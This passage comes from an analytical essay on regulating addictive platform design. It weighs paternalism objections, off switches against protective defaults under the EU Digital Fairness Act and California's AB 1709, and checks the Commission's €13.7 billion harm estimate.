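A platform could also keep people's reactions to such messages out of its training data, and regulators could ask for results from both during and after the measure. Luo and colleagues followed users for two months. The campaign would have looked successful in a test that measured only how many people watched the reminders.

### Paternalism and the off switch

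When a restriction applies to adults, critics object that the state is protecting people from things they enjoy. In response to the Digital Fairness Act, the Washington think tank ITIF (2026) said that "addictive design" confuses addiction with attention and engagement. It noted that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, and argued that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

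CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) argues that strict rules could take useful features away from people who use them responsibly, and could push vulnerable people to evade the rules or move to less safe services. The think tank report had support or input from TikTok, Snapchat and other companies, which is a reason for caution, but people in the toxicity experiment did shift some of their time to other sites.

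Novelists also want to keep readers up late, but unlike AI companies, they can't test twenty versions of the next chapter on readers and publish the one they read longest. Albert and colleagues argue that such differences in power and information let companies undermine users' autonomy. On this view, a restriction can help people do what they had already decided to do.

There is good evidence that many people want help limiting their screen time. In 2022 the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported an experiment that let people set limits on their own future screen time. People given this option used their phones substantially less, which someone content with their habits would have no reason to do. Using a model, the economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. Because such problems don't explain most use, a rule that removed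 every engaging feature for adults would take away a lot that people want.

An off switch seems to respect both users who want a feature and those who don't, and Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act mostly relies on one for features such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal compares this to cookie banners, which were so tedious to click through that users' frustration became an argument against privacy law. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred that people opt in. People who answer consultations aren't typical consumers, and this figure leaves out those who opposed action, so it doesn't show what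 most Europeans want.

Someone has to choose the default settings, and at present the company does. Adults should keep the final decision, but there is no good reason for a company that profits from longer sessions to choose the default. When Meta hid like counts by default, 65% of users brought them back, so a protective default need not stop people from using a feature they want. If autoplay were off by default, people who wanted it could turn it on with one tap, provided the app remembered their choice.

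Smalley reports that the companies suing over AB 1709 want parents to decide for their children. Common Sense Media answers that parents can't "out-parent an algorithm" built to keep children scrolling. Parents would also have to do the work of managing the controls, and a parent with three children and five apps has fifteen sets of them. A protective default that parents can change, as in California's earlier law SB 976, is less work for parents than an off switch and gives them more say than AB 1709.

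### The Commission's €13.7 billion estimate

The €13.7 billion of harm that the Digital Fairness Act could prevent each year includes the value of lost time, as Domínguez de Olazábal notes, so the total depends partly on the value the Commission puts on an hour. The Commission's previous estimate, from its 2024 review of consumer law, was at least €7.9 billion a year and counted only financial losses. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission publishes long-awaited Digital Fitness Check* (2024) compares that figure with compliance costs for businesses of no more than €737 million a year.

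The earlier estimate of €7.9 billion covered harm that consumers were already suffering, while the new estimate of €13.7 billion covers harm that new measures could prevent, so the difference between them is not the value of lost time. The €737 million was the cost of complying with existing law, which makes it a poor guide to the cost of redesigning feeds.

The €13.7 billion benefit comes to about €30 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million people. If all of it were lost time, valued at €10 an hour, it would amount to three hours a year, or half a minute a day, which is a modest claim. Only part of the sum can concern engagement, because the Act is a general consumer law that also covers matters such as subscriptions and AI agents that act for consumers. The total includes, for example, the benefit to someone who escapes an unwanted gym subscription.

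The share that does come from addictive features depends on how many people turn them off. Suppose autoplay adds three unwanted minutes a day to the average user's viewing. If 4% of users turn it off, this saves an average of 0.12 minutes per user per day. If autoplay were off by default and 35% left it off, as with Meta's like counts, it would save 1.05 minutes, nearly nine times as much.
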